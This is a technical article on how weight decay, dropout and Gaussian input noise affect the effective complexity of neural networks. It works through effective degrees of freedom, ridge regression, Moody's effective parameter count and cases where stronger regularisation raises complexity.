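# Dropout, input corruption and weight decay: how far each reduces the effective complexity of a neural network

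## The three settings and what effective complexity means

Weight decay, dropout and input corruption alter how a neural network trains without changing its architecture. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units, and input corruption damages the training inputs before they enter the network. Each is controlled by an adjustable number, and each is generally thought to make the fitted network simpler than its parameter count suggests.

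Dropout, input corruption and weight decay are all remedies for overfitting. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, mostly weights, and training adjusts them to make a loss small on a set of examples. A typical loss is the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the targets. Some patterns in any finite training set are accidental. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) attribute these to sampling noise, which creates patterns in the training set that are absent from test data, even when both come from the same distribution. A network flexible enough to fit them lowers its training error but does no better on new data, so overfitting shows up as a gap between training and test error.

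Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, wrote that a model that is too limited misses structure in the data and one that is too complex fits the noise. The paper lists two established remedies, cutting the number of free parameters and adding a penalty to the loss, and analyses adding noise to the inputs as a third. Bishop's technical report from the same year, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, treats all three, along with early stopping, as forms of complexity control.

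### Weight decay

Plain gradient descent moves the weight vector θ against the gradient of the loss L, with a step size that the learning rate α sets:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇L(θₜ)

One way to add shrinkage is to put an L2 penalty, λ times the sum of squared weights, into the loss. The penalty adds 2λθₜ to the gradient, and the update becomes

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − 2αλ)θₜ − α∇L(θₜ)

Another way is to leave the loss as it is and simply remove a fraction κ of every weight at each step:

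θₜ₊₁ = (1 − κ)θₜ − α∇L(θₜ)

These updates coincide when κ = 2αλ. (Many papers put a ½ in front of the penalty, which removes the 2.) Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, call this equivalence well known but point out an often overlooked consequence: if one value of κ is best, the best λ changes whenever the learning rate does.

The equality depends on plain gradient descent. Momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running combination of past ones, already breaks it, according to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025). Adam, a popular optimiser, breaks it more seriously because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's contribution to the step as well. If two weights are equal in size but one typically has gradients a hundred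 times larger, the penalty shrinks that weight roughly a hundred times more slowly. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no choice of λ makes the penalty match true weight decay for an optimiser like this, unless it scales every weight alike.

Their alternative, AdamW, applies the shrinkage outside the division. This is decoupled weight decay. In the form that Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, use, the whole step is

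θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε) − αωθₜ

where m̂ₜ is a running average of the gradients, v̂ₜ a running average of their squares, ε a small constant that prevents division by zero, and ω the decay coefficient. Every weight now loses the same fraction αω per step. If Adam's scaling factors stayed frozen, this would still amount to an L2 penalty, only with each squared weight multiplied by its own factor. In practice the factors change at every step, so results derived for a fixed L2 penalty carry over to AdamW only as a guide.

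How much decay a published value of ω produces depends on the implementation. PyTorch multiplies the decay by the learning rate α, which Loshchilov and Hutter's original algorithm does not do. In PyTorch, therefore, only the product αω matters, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) explains. Han and colleagues give ω = 0.1 as the usual default for language models. With PyTorch's convention and a learning rate of 0.0003, that removes 0.003% of each weight per step. Under the original convention it would remove 10% per step, before any schedule scales it down.

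In 2017, Loshchilov and Hutter reported that AdamW reduced image classifiers' test error by about 15% relative to Adam with an L2 penalty. AdamW later became a standard optimiser for language models, though by July 2026 *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* described frontier training as moving to Muon, a newer optimiser.

### Dropout and corrupted inputs

Dropout acts on units instead of weights. Hinton (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced it as the random omission of half the hidden units on each training case. With a dropout rate δ, the version now in common use replaces a unit's output h by

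h̃ = r h/(1 − δ), where r = 0 with probability δ and r = 1 otherwise

and draws r afresh for every unit and every training example. Dividing by 1 − δ keeps the average of h̃ equal to h. The variance of h̃ is h²δ/(1 − δ), so at δ = 0.5 the noise has a standard deviation as large as the output itself. Once training ends, every unit stays on and nothing needs rescaling. Since any subset of n units may survive a given draw, training runs over a collection of 2ⁿ possible thinned networks, all sharing one set of weights.

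Srivastava and colleagues originally kept each unit with probability p during training and multiplied its outgoing weights by p at test time, instead of scaling during training. They note that the two versions are equivalent after suitable changes to the learning rate and the initial weights. In their paper, p is the probability of keeping a unit, but in PyTorch's *Dropout* it is the probability of zeroing one, so p = 0.8 in the paper corresponds to p = 0.2 in PyTorch.

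Input corruption applies the same kind of noise to the data. Zeroing sets each input value to 0 with probability q. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, used it to train networks that reconstruct a clean input from a corrupted copy. They zeroed a fixed fraction of the values in each example, chosen at random, and did not scale up the remaining values by 1/(1 − q) to compensate. The lack of scaling is the main difference between their procedure and dropout on the input layer, and it makes the average input during training smaller than the clean input the network receives afterwards.

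Gaussian corruption instead adds a random vector ξ to the input, x̃ = x + ξ, where every component of ξ has mean zero and an adjustable variance η². With either kind of corruption, the noise is redrawn each time an example is used. Bishop's informal reason for expecting this to help is that the noise smears out each data point, so the network has trouble fitting any one of them precisely. Vincent and colleagues reject the view that input noise is equivalent to weight decay in non-linear networks.

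### Capacity, fitted complexity and the parameter count

"Complexity" has at least two meanings here. Capacity describes the set of all functions the network could compute with some choice of weights. Measures of capacity in learning theory include the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that functions in the set can label in every possible way, and Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the best function in the set can match random signs. Fitted complexity describes the one function that a particular training procedure produced from particular data.

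*Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) compares a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares with the same model fitted under a strong L2 penalty. The set of available functions and its Rademacher complexity are the same in both cases, but the two fitted models can differ greatly in how closely they follow the data.

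Srivastava and colleagues write that dropping units should reduce a network's capacity, because on average only (1 − δ)n of a layer's n units are present. They recommend making the layer larger by a factor of 1/(1 − δ) to compensate. This may be fine as a rule of thumb, but capacity in the strict sense does not change, because the finished network has all n units and its weights can take any values. Corrupting the inputs also leaves capacity unchanged, as does an L2 penalty, which discourages some functions without excluding them. The penalty does connect to capacity if one defines a smaller set that contains only networks with weights below some total size. So the claim that these settings simplify a network has to be about the fitted network.

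The parameter count is a poor measure of either kind of complexity. Two linear layers with no non-linearity between them can compute only what a single matrix could, however many weights they hold. Yet the sign of sin(ax), which has only one parameter, a, can label arbitrarily many suitably placed points in any pattern. As for fitted complexity, a network with many parameters need not overfit badly. Srivastava and colleagues trained a dropout network with more than 65 million parameters on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and it misclassified only 0.95% of the test images.

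Patil and colleagues show the same problem in a much smaller setting. They ran least squares on 100 samples while raising the number of features from 1 to 300. As they added features, the test error fell, rose to a peak, then fell again, a pattern called "double descent". The model that predicted best had more features than samples.

### Effective degrees of freedom

A better measure of fitted complexity starts from the gap between training and test error. Suppose the inputs x₁, …, xₙ are fixed and each target is yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where μᵢ is the true mean and the noise terms εᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance σ². A fitting procedure takes the targets and returns fitted values ŷᵢ. Now imagine repeating the whole exercise many times, with the same inputs and new noise. If the procedure chases noise, then ŷᵢ will tend to be high whenever yᵢ happens to be high. The effective degrees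 of freedom add up this tendency:

df = (1/σ²) Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The definition is due to the statistician Bradley Efron. A procedure that ignores the targets scores 0. One that reproduces every target exactly (ŷᵢ = yᵢ) scores n, whatever it predicts between the data points, so all such networks get the same score. Predicting the mean of the targets everywhere gives Cov(ȳ, yᵢ) = σ²/n for each i and a total score of 1, which matches the model's one adjustable number.

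Efron's identity ties this number to the error gap. Let y′ᵢ be a fresh target at the same input, with the same mean μᵢ and new noise. Optimism is the expected error on the fresh targets minus the expected error on the training targets, both averaged over the n points. The proof, which Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2017), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, set out line by line, takes three steps. Since y′ᵢ is independent of ŷᵢ,

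E(y′ᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(ŷᵢ − μᵢ)²

The training target is not independent of ŷᵢ, so its cross term survives:

E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(ŷᵢ − μᵢ)² − 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Subtract the second line from the first and average over i:

optimism = (2/n) Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = (2σ²/n) df

The identity holds for any procedure, including a neural network that uses randomness of its own, such as dropout masks, provided the fresh targets are also independent of that randomness. It does require squared error. It also concerns new targets at the old inputs, whereas a test set normally has new inputs as well. Patil and colleagues note that the two kinds of test error usually behave alike for smooth functions of a few variables but can differ greatly in high dimensions.

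### The hat matrix

For many classical methods the fitted values are a fixed linear function of the targets, ŷ = Hy, where the matrix H depends on the inputs but not on y. Statisticians call H the hat matrix because it puts the hat on y. The noise terms are independent, so only yᵢ's own contribution to ŷᵢ counts, and Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = σ²Hᵢᵢ. Summing over i and dividing by σ² gives

df = tr(H)

where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries. For least squares on p linearly independent features, with the data in an n × p matrix X, the hat matrix is X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. A trace does not change when the factors of a product rotate, so tr(H) = tr(XᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹) = tr(I) = p, with I the p × p identity matrix. This is what fixes the scale: a procedure with 10 degrees of freedom has the same optimism as least squares on 10 features. With 100 observations, σ² = 1 and a correctly specified linear model, 10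 features give an expected training error of 0.9 and an expected error on fresh targets of 1.1. With 50 features the figures are 0.5 and 1.5.

*Degrees of Freedom* (Wang, Zhao and Fan, 2023) compares the number of free parameters with the degrees of freedom for a range of methods. The simpler cases show that the two are only loosely connected.

| Fitting procedure | Free parameters | Effective degrees of freedom |
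|---|---|---|
| Mean of the targets | 1 | 1 |
| Least squares on p features | p | p |
| Linear regression with an L2 penalty | p | fewer than p |
| Average of the k nearest neighbours | none | n/k |
| Least squares on the k features that fit best | k | more than k |

Choosing features by how well they fit is itself a way of following the data, and the parameter count misses it.

### Sensitivity to the targets

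In 1998 the statistician Jianming Ye proposed what Wang and colleagues describe as an extension of the linear-model idea to complex procedures, under the name generalised degrees of freedom. Ye's reading is about sensitivity: nudge one observation, refit, see how far the fitted value at that point moves, and add up the responses over all points. In symbols,

df = Σᵢ ∂E[ŷᵢ]/∂μᵢ

For Gaussian noise, this equals the covariance definition. Differentiating the Gaussian density of yᵢ with respect to its mean μᵢ multiplies the density by (yᵢ − μᵢ)/σ², so the derivative of E[ŷᵢ] is E[ŷᵢ(yᵢ − μᵢ)]/σ², which is Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)/σ². When the fitted values vary smoothly with the targets, one can also average the derivatives ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ, which for a linear fit are the diagonal entries of H.

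This version suits neural networks because it needs no formula for the fit, only the ability to rerun or simulate the training. It also explains some results that look odd if complexity is judged by parameter count. Elder (2020), in *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, compared a single decision tree with an average of several trees, each grown on a resampled copy of the data. The average has more parts, but it had fewer generalised degrees of freedom on Elder's two-dimensional problem, presumably because averaging damps the response to any one target. Elder advises measuring complexity by function rather than form. Counting parameters also causes practical problems. Hauenstein (2017) describes ecologists as having to choose between machine-learning models and AIC, a standard score for comparing models that relies on the parameter count.

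Janson and colleagues think the name "degrees of freedom" promises too much. Their main example has two observations, both with true mean A and noise of variance 1. The procedure may keep only one of them and must predict zero for the other, and it picks whichever choice gives the smaller training error. When A is large, a tiny change in the noise flips the fit from roughly (A, 0) to roughly (0, A). In their simulation with A = 10,000, this model with a single coefficient had about 5,630 degrees of freedom. Tightening a constraint can also raise the number in less contrived cases, including regression under a fixed cap on the size of the coefficients. (With a fixed multiplier λ in linear regression it can only fall.)

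This objection seems to me to count more against the word "complexity" than against the measurement, because a procedure that unstable does have an enormous gap between training and test error. But it means we can't assume that raising a setting will lower effective complexity, especially in neural networks, where a small change in the data may lead training to a quite different solution. Lower effective complexity also isn't always better, because test error is training error plus optimism, and a network that ignores its targets has no optimism but can still have a high training error.

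### Other yardsticks and the question to test

Degrees of freedom are expensive to measure in large networks, and researchers often report something else:

- The weight norm is the overall size of the weights, usually the square root of their summed squares.
- Rank is the number of independent directions in a weight matrix or in a layer's outputs.
- The random-label test replaces the true labels with random ones and checks how many of them the network can still learn.

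The question for each setting is whether raising λ (or ω), δ, q or η², with everything else held fixed, lowers the measured complexity of the fitted network. The answer may depend on how the network is trained as well as on the setting. Han and colleagues write that weight decay mainly shrank weights and controlled capacity when networks passed over the same data many times. They say that in language models that see most of their text only once, it now mainly keeps optimisation stable and helps it converge.

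## Weight decay in linear regression and in a small sigmoid network

Weight decay is easiest to understand in linear regression with an L2 penalty (ridge regression), because a few lines of algebra give the model's effective degrees of freedom. This model is about the smallest possible neural network, with one layer, one output and no non-linearity.

### The ridge formula

Ridge regression chooses the coefficients β that minimise ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖², where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so (XᵀX + λI)β = Xᵀy, and the fitted values are

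ŷ = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

The matrix in front of y depends only on the inputs and λ. It is therefore a hat matrix, and its trace is the number of degrees of freedom. Rotating the factors turns that trace into tr(XᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹). Call the eigenvalues of XᵀX d₁, …, dₚ. Adding λI raises each of them by λ and leaves the eigenvectors alone, so the product has eigenvalues dⱼ/(dⱼ + λ). A trace is the sum of the eigenvalues:

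df(λ) = Σⱼ dⱼ/(dⱼ + λ)

Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of inputs, and each direction contributes somewhere between 0 and 1. With no penalty and p independent features, every direction contributes 1 and the total is p. Every term shrinks as λ grows, so the total can only fall, though it reaches 0 only in the limit. Here are the contributions for four features whose eigenvalues are 100, 10, 1 and 0.1:

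| Eigenvalue | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Total | 4 | 2.490 | 1.510 |

The model has four coefficients in every column, but with 100 observations and noise of variance 1, its optimism falls from 0.08 to about 0.05 and then 0.03.

The penalty shrinks the fit most along directions with small eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared training inputs along its direction, so it is small when the inputs hardly vary that way. For example, the difference between two nearly identical features varies much less than their sum. Moving the fitted values a distance c using a direction with eigenvalue d takes a coefficient of c/√d, which adds λc²/d to the penalty. If least squares would move the fitted values a distance z, ridge regression minimises (z − c)² + λc²/d,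 which gives c = z·d/(d + λ), or half the least-squares distance when λ equals d.

Least squares also estimates coefficients worst in the weak directions, with variance σ²/d, so it makes some sense for the penalty to shrink those most. But the amount of shrinkage doesn't depend on how much a direction matters for the target. If the target depends on the small difference between two similar features, ridge will suppress the effect of that difference. Shrinkage also depends on the units. Recording a feature in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its sum of squares by 10,000 and largely exempts it from the penalty.

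The formula applies to new targets at the training inputs. For new inputs, Patil and colleagues proved that what they call intrinsic degrees of freedom, which exclude any contribution from bias, also fall steadily towards 0 as λ grows.

### Two effects in a linear network

Fewer degrees of freedom don't guarantee better predictions, because shrinkage also biases the fit. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, analyzed this trade-off for a linear network with N inputs. The training targets come from a "teacher", a network of the same form with fixed weights u. The learner uses gradient descent with an L2 penalty. Krogh and Hertz track the difference between its weights and the teacher's separately along each eigenvector of the input matrix, with eigenvalue a (d/N in their scaling).

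When there are fewer training examples than inputs, some directions have a = 0 because no training example has any component along them. The training error doesn't depend on the weight components in those directions, so without weight decay they keep their initial values. With any λ above zero, they shrink in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is training time. Even a tiny amount of decay therefore selects the shortest weight vector that fits the examples, which Krogh and Hertz state is the best choice on average.

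This first effect does not lower the effective degrees of freedom, because the leftover components never depended on the targets and do not affect the fitted values at the training inputs. Removing them shortens the weight vector and improves predictions at new inputs, but the effective degrees of freedom are defined only at the training inputs and do not reflect that improvement.

The second effect appears when the teacher's answers contain random errors of variance σ². Once training has settled, the expected squared error along a direction in which the teacher's weight is u is

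(λ²u² + σ²a)/(a + λ)²

The λ²u² term is the error from shrinking a weight that should be there, and the σ²a term is the error from fitting noise. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = σ²/u². The eigenvalue cancels, so the same λ can be optimal in every direction. Averaged over random teachers, the best λ is the noise variance divided by the mean squared teacher weight.

Krogh and Hertz plotted a case with σ² = λ = 0.2, which is the optimal λ if the mean squared teacher weight is 1. In a direction with a = 0.05, the formula gives an error of 4 without decay and 0.8 with it. In a direction with a = 2, the error only falls from 0.1 to 0.09, so nearly all the benefit comes from weak directions. Making the fit simpler by raising λ past the optimum increases the error. For example, raising λ to 2 would cut the stronger direction's degrees of freedom to one half but increase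 its error to 0.275.

For networks with hidden layers, Krogh and Hertz used a linear approximation of the network around a set of weights that fits the data. The argument about noise then holds with the same best λ, provided the errors in the targets are small. The argument for the shortest weight vector is no longer a proof, and they appealed instead to Ockham's razor, calling that solution the least complex "in a loose sense".

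Krogh and Hertz tested weight decay on NetTalk, a task in which a network learns to pronounce English text. The network had 40 hidden units and about 8,400 weights. It was trained on 400 to 5,000 words and tested on 1,000 others. With λ = 0.00008, squared error on the test words fell clearly, while the share of wrong phonemes fell by a smaller proportion. Values of 0.00005 and 0.0001 gave basically the same curves. The experiment supports using weight decay to reduce test error, but Krogh and Hertz did not measure the complexity of the fitted networks.

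### Moody's effective number of parameters

At the same conference, Moody (1991), in *The Effective Number of Parameters*, offered a way to calculate complexity for a non-linear network. The main result relates expected test error to expected training error:

test error ≈ training error + 2σ²p_eff(λ)/n

This has the form of Efron's identity, with p_eff(λ) in the place of the degrees of freedom. (If the noise level varies between inputs, σ² becomes a weighted average.) To derive it, Moody treated the noise in the targets as a small disturbance to a fit on noise-free data and kept terms up to second order. For a network f with weights w, the effective number of parameters is

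p_eff(λ) = ½ Σᵢ Σ_α Σ_β T_iα (U⁻¹)_αβ T_iβ

where i runs over training points and α and β run over weights. The formula traces what happens after a small nudge to one target:

- T_iα is the second derivative of the summed training error with respect to target yᵢ and weight w_α. It gives the force that the nudge exerts on that weight. For squared error it equals −2 ∂f(xᵢ)/∂w_α, so weights that strongly affect the output at xᵢ feel the most force.
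- U is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective, penalty included, with respect to the weights. It measures how stiffly the objective holds the weights in place, and its inverse converts the force into a movement. The L2 penalty adds 2λ to every diagonal entry, which makes the weights harder to move.
- T_iβ converts that movement back into a change in the fitted value at xᵢ. The ½ removes a leftover factor of 2 from the squared error.

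Each point's term is therefore ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ, the sensitivity of the fitted value to its own target. In a linear model, T = −2X and U = 2(XᵀX + λI), and the sum of these terms reduces to the ridge formula.

A simpler version treats the network as linear in its weights near the solution. For squared error, U has three parts: products of first derivatives of the network, second derivatives multiplied by the residuals yᵢ − f(xᵢ), and the penalty. The linearised version drops the second-derivative part, which leaves the ridge formula with X replaced by the matrix of derivatives ∂f(xᵢ)/∂w_α. This should be accurate if the residuals are tiny or the network is nearly linear in its weights, but neither condition holds very well with noisy data and sigmoid units.

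Moody tested both versions of the formula for p_eff on data from a sum of three sigmoids (S-shaped curves) plus uniform noise. The fitted model was also a sum of three sigmoids, trained with an L2 penalty on sets of 50 points. To get a value of p_eff without using the formula, he averaged the training and test errors over 10 such sets and solved the equation above. The full formula matched this value to within experimental error across the range of λ, but the linearised formula matched it only when λ was very large.

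So the curvature of the network mattered even with only three sigmoids. The test gives just modest support for the full formula, though, because ten training sets leave wide error bars and the model had the same form as the function that produced the data.

The formula also describes only small changes around one solution. Moody (1994), in *Prediction Risk and Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, treats each local minimum of the training error as a separate predictor and estimates the test error of the one that training found. If a slightly different target would have led training to another minimum, the covariance definition of degrees of freedom would include that jump, but p_eff does not. Moody also lists the conditions under which the number of weights could be used in place of p_eff: independent noise of equal variance, a network able to represent the true function, no weight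 decay, and negligible non-linearity. Moody thought that essentially every network fitted to real data would violate at least one of them.

Later critics objected to the assumption that inputs are fixed. Alippi (1999), in *FPE-Based Criteria to Dimension Feedforward Neural Topologies*, pointed out that the correction vanishes when targets are noise-free, so Moody's criterion picks the network with the lowest training error. That is correct if the network is tested on the training inputs, where the noise-free targets are the same, but it is a poor choice when examples are few and the test inputs are new. Mao and Jain (1997), in *A note on the effective number of parameters in nonlinear learning systems*, also allowed noise in the test inputs, which widened the gap between training and test error and raised the effective number of parameters.

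### When a stronger penalty raises the degrees of freedom

Moody also wrote that p_eff falls as λ grows for every kind of weight decay or regulariser, and said this was evident in the linearised formula. That is true for ridge regression, but for a network it doesn't follow even from the linearised formula, because the formula's derivatives depend on the weights, which change with λ.

More regularisation does not always mean fewer degrees of freedom, even in linear models. Kaufman and Rosset (2014), in *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?*, compared two ways of restraining coefficients. The penalised form adds λ times the size of the coefficients to the training error, while the constrained form minimises the training error subject to a cap on that size. Ridge measures size by the sum of squares, and the lasso, a related method that sets some coefficients exactly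 to zero, uses the sum of absolute values.

| Method | Change | Fall in degrees of freedom guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised ridge | Larger λ | Yes |
| Constrained ridge | From no cap to some cap | Yes |
| Constrained ridge | From one cap to a tighter one | No |
| Penalised lasso | Larger λ | No |
| Constrained lasso | From no cap to some cap | Yes |
| Constrained lasso | From one cap to a tighter one | No |

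With penalised ridge, optimism is guaranteed to fall as λ rises as long as the noise is uncorrelated, even if its variance differs between observations. The same guarantee holds for penalties that weight the squared coefficients unequally. The guarantees for adding a cap hold for any convex set of allowed fits, under conditions that normally distributed noise of equal variance satisfies.

A small example of theirs shows how a tighter restriction can increase effective complexity. Of the two observations, the first has a target, y₁, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the second has a target that is always 2. The looser procedure allows any pair of fitted values in the unit disc. The tighter one allows only pairs on the horizontal line segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which lies inside the disc. Each procedure picks the allowed point nearest to the data.

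The nearest point on the segment is (y₁, 0). The first fitted value equals its target, so their covariance is the variance of y₁, which is 1/3. The second target is constant, so its covariance with its fitted value is zero. With n = 2, the optimism is (2/2) × 1/3 = 1/3.

On the disc, the data point always lies outside, and the nearest allowed point is where a line from the centre to the data crosses the rim. The first fitted value is y₁/√(y₁² + 4), and its covariance with y₁ is

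E[y₁²/√(y₁² + 4)] = √5/2 − 2 ln((1 + √5)/2) ≈ 0.156

The optimism is therefore about 0.156, less than half that of the tighter procedure. When y₁ changes slightly near zero, the fit on the segment changes by the same amount, while the fit on the rim changes by only half as much. The restriction also raises the average training error from about 0.59 to 2, so the expected test error rises from about 0.74 to 2.33.

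This example uses a disc and a segment instead of a regression. For constrained ridge, Kaufman and Rosset needed observations with quite different noise variances (0.1 and 3) to produce a reversal, and they describe the case as contrived. Their lasso example is more ordinary, with three features and 1,001 observations. Over 5,000 simulated data sets, the penalised lasso had more degrees of freedom and a higher training error at λ = 0.5 than at λ = 0.1. The degrees of freedom of a penalised lasso equal the expected number of non-zero coefficients, which can increase when the penalty does.

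Penalised and constrained ridge regression have different degrees of freedom, even though for any one data set each λ has a matching cap on the size of the weights that yields the same fit. Degrees of freedom measure how the fit responds when the targets change, and the matching cap changes with the targets. Fixing λ therefore gives a different response from fixing the cap.

Weight decay fixes the multiplier λ, which is safer than fixing a bound on the size of the weights. But the proof that degrees of freedom fall as λ rises in ridge regression relies on a hat matrix that does not depend on the targets. A sigmoid network has no such matrix, so whether its degrees of freedom also fall has to be measured.

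### Small sigmoid networks measured directly

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, made that measurement on networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and a yes-or-no target. They avoided Moody's formula because the matrix of second derivatives takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable for large or highly non-linear networks. Instead they flipped 20 of the 200 training labels, refitted the network, and repeated this until every label had been flipped many times. The slope of each fitted value against its own label estimates that point's sensitivity, and the sum of the slopes estimates the degrees of freedom. In the main comparison the labels were random and unrelated to the inputs, so the network could fit only noise.

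| Inputs | Hidden units | Weights | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 2 | 9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 2 continuous | 2 | 9 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 2 continuous | 10 | 41 | 39.1 | 12.1 | 6.6 |
| 8 binary | 10 | 101 | 124.2 | 94.2 | 59.3 |

Stronger weight decay lowered the degrees of freedom in all 27 combinations of inputs and hidden units that Zhou and Landsittel tabulated, with no reversal like the lasso's. They tried only three values of λ, all within a range long recommended for this kind of loss, so stronger decay could still raise the degrees of freedom at other values.

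The parameter count is again a poor guide to effective complexity. Two binary inputs can take only four combinations, which caps the first network at about 4 degrees of freedom despite its 9 weights. The network with 101 weights had about 124 degrees of freedom at the weakest decay. A linearised formula cannot give more than 101, because each of its terms is at most 1. The excess must therefore come from the network's non-linear response to its labels.

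Stronger weight decay also reduced the effect of network size on the degrees of freedom. With two continuous inputs, going from 2 to 10 hidden units nearly quadrupled the degrees of freedom at λ = 0.01 but raised them by only about a third at λ = 0.1.

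## Gaussian noise added to a network's inputs

Adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to the inputs behaves like adding a penalty to the loss. Unlike weight decay, which acts on the weights directly, this penalty depends on the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which is large when a small change in the input changes the output a lot. Bishop derived this result in 1995, and many later papers start from his derivation.

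### From noise to a penalty

Take one example with input x and target y, and a network with a single output f(x). Training replaces x with x + ξ, where the components of ξ are independent and have mean zero and variance η². If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξᵀ∇f + ½ξᵀ(∇²f)ξ

where ∇f holds the first derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs and ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives. Put this into the squared error and keep terms up to second order in ξ:

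(f(x + ξ) − y)² ≈ (f − y)² + 2(f − y)ξᵀ∇f + (ξᵀ∇f)² + (f − y)ξᵀ(∇²f)ξ

Now average over the noise. The term with a single ξ disappears because ξ has mean zero. In the other two, the product ξᵢξⱼ averages to η² if i = j and to zero otherwise. This leaves

average loss ≈ (f − y)² + η²‖∇f‖² + η²(f − y)Δf

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ². (Bishop's journal paper has a stray ½ in front of the last term, which Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, repeat. Bishop's technical report has it right.)

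The gradient term is never negative, but the second-derivative term can have either sign. Bishop argued that it can be dropped. With unlimited data, every input comes with many targets, and since the term is linear in y, their average m(x) can stand in for y. A flexible enough network trained without noise would output exactly m(x). Small noise moves the output by an amount proportional to η², so at the minimum f − m is of order η² and the whole term is of order η⁴. The individual errors f − y can still be large, as long as they average out at each input. What remains is

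(f − y)² + η²‖∇f‖²

Derivative penalties like this one are called Tikhonov regularisation. *Learning Spin Hamiltonians from Interacting Magnon Spectra* (2026) uses the small-noise expansion to explain how noisy training data regularise a network that infers the parameters of a physical model from spectra.

### The linear case is ridge regression

For a linear model f(x) = xᵀβ, the gradient is β at every input and the second derivatives are zero. Nothing needs to be dropped, and the result is exact however large the noise is. Summed over n examples, the average loss is

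‖y − Xβ‖² + nη²‖β‖²

Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs of a linear regression amounts to ridge regression with λ = nη². Guo, Lyu and Chen (2002), in *Regularization Parameter Estimation for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found the same factor of n. The noise doesn't penalise an intercept, because an intercept doesn't affect the output's gradient with respect to the inputs.

The ridge formula now gives the degrees of freedom. If sⱼ² = dⱼ/n is the mean squared input along direction j, then

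df = Σⱼ sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + η²)

A direction therefore contributes half as much to the effective complexity as it would without noise when the noise variance equals the variance of the data along it. In the earlier example with four features and 100 observations, noise variances of 0.01 and 0.1 have the same effect as λ = 1 and λ = 10, respectively.

The factor of n also means that noise of a fixed size shrinks the coefficients by the same proportion however much data there is, whereas the effect of a fixed λ weakens as data accumulate.

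### Yes-or-no targets

When the target is 0 or 1 and the output is a probability, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −y ln f − (1 − y) ln(1 − f). The same steps lead to the penalty

½η²‖∇f‖²/(f(1 − f))

The probability f normally comes from passing a score a through a sigmoid. Written in terms of the score, the penalty is ½η²f(1 − f)‖∇a‖², and its weight falls from 0.25 at an output of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.99. A confident network can therefore have a steep score and incur only a small penalty. Bishop writes the penalty in terms of the output, which he calls y, and the weight is then 1/(y(1 − y)), which rises from 4 at an output of 0.5 to about 101 at 0.99. This doesn't mean that noise mainly penalises confident predictions, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there and the output changes little with the score. If the score is linear in the inputs, the penalty doesn't depend on the labels,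 which is also true of dropout in logistic regression.

### What the dropped term does

Bishop's conclusion that the same network minimises the loss with or without the second-derivative term is too strong. The term is nearly zero at the minimum, but the minimum's position depends on how each term changes with the weights. The derivative of η²(f − m)Δf with respect to a weight w contains η²(∂f/∂w)Δf, which does not vanish when f = m and is of the same order as the gradient penalty's effect.

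A sine wave shows the size of the discrepancy. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line, the average target is sin x, and the network can represent any function. Training with Gaussian noise then gives e^(−η²/2) sin x, while the gradient penalty gives sin x/(1 + η²). At η² = 0.02, noise lowers the peaks by about 1% and the penalty by about 2%. The penalty's effect remains about twice as large however small the noise is. Halving the penalty would fix this example but would be wrong for a linear model, where the full nη² penalty is exact.

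The reason is easier to see without the Taylor expansion. For any noise, the average squared error is exactly

(average output − y)² + variance of the output

The gradient penalty approximates the variance of the output under noise. The dropped second-derivative term comes from the squared error of the average output, because the average around x is about f + ½η²Δf, not f. At a peak, the average is lower than the clean output, and the network can compensate by keeping its peaks higher. Noise therefore smooths the function, but often less than the gradient penalty alone would.

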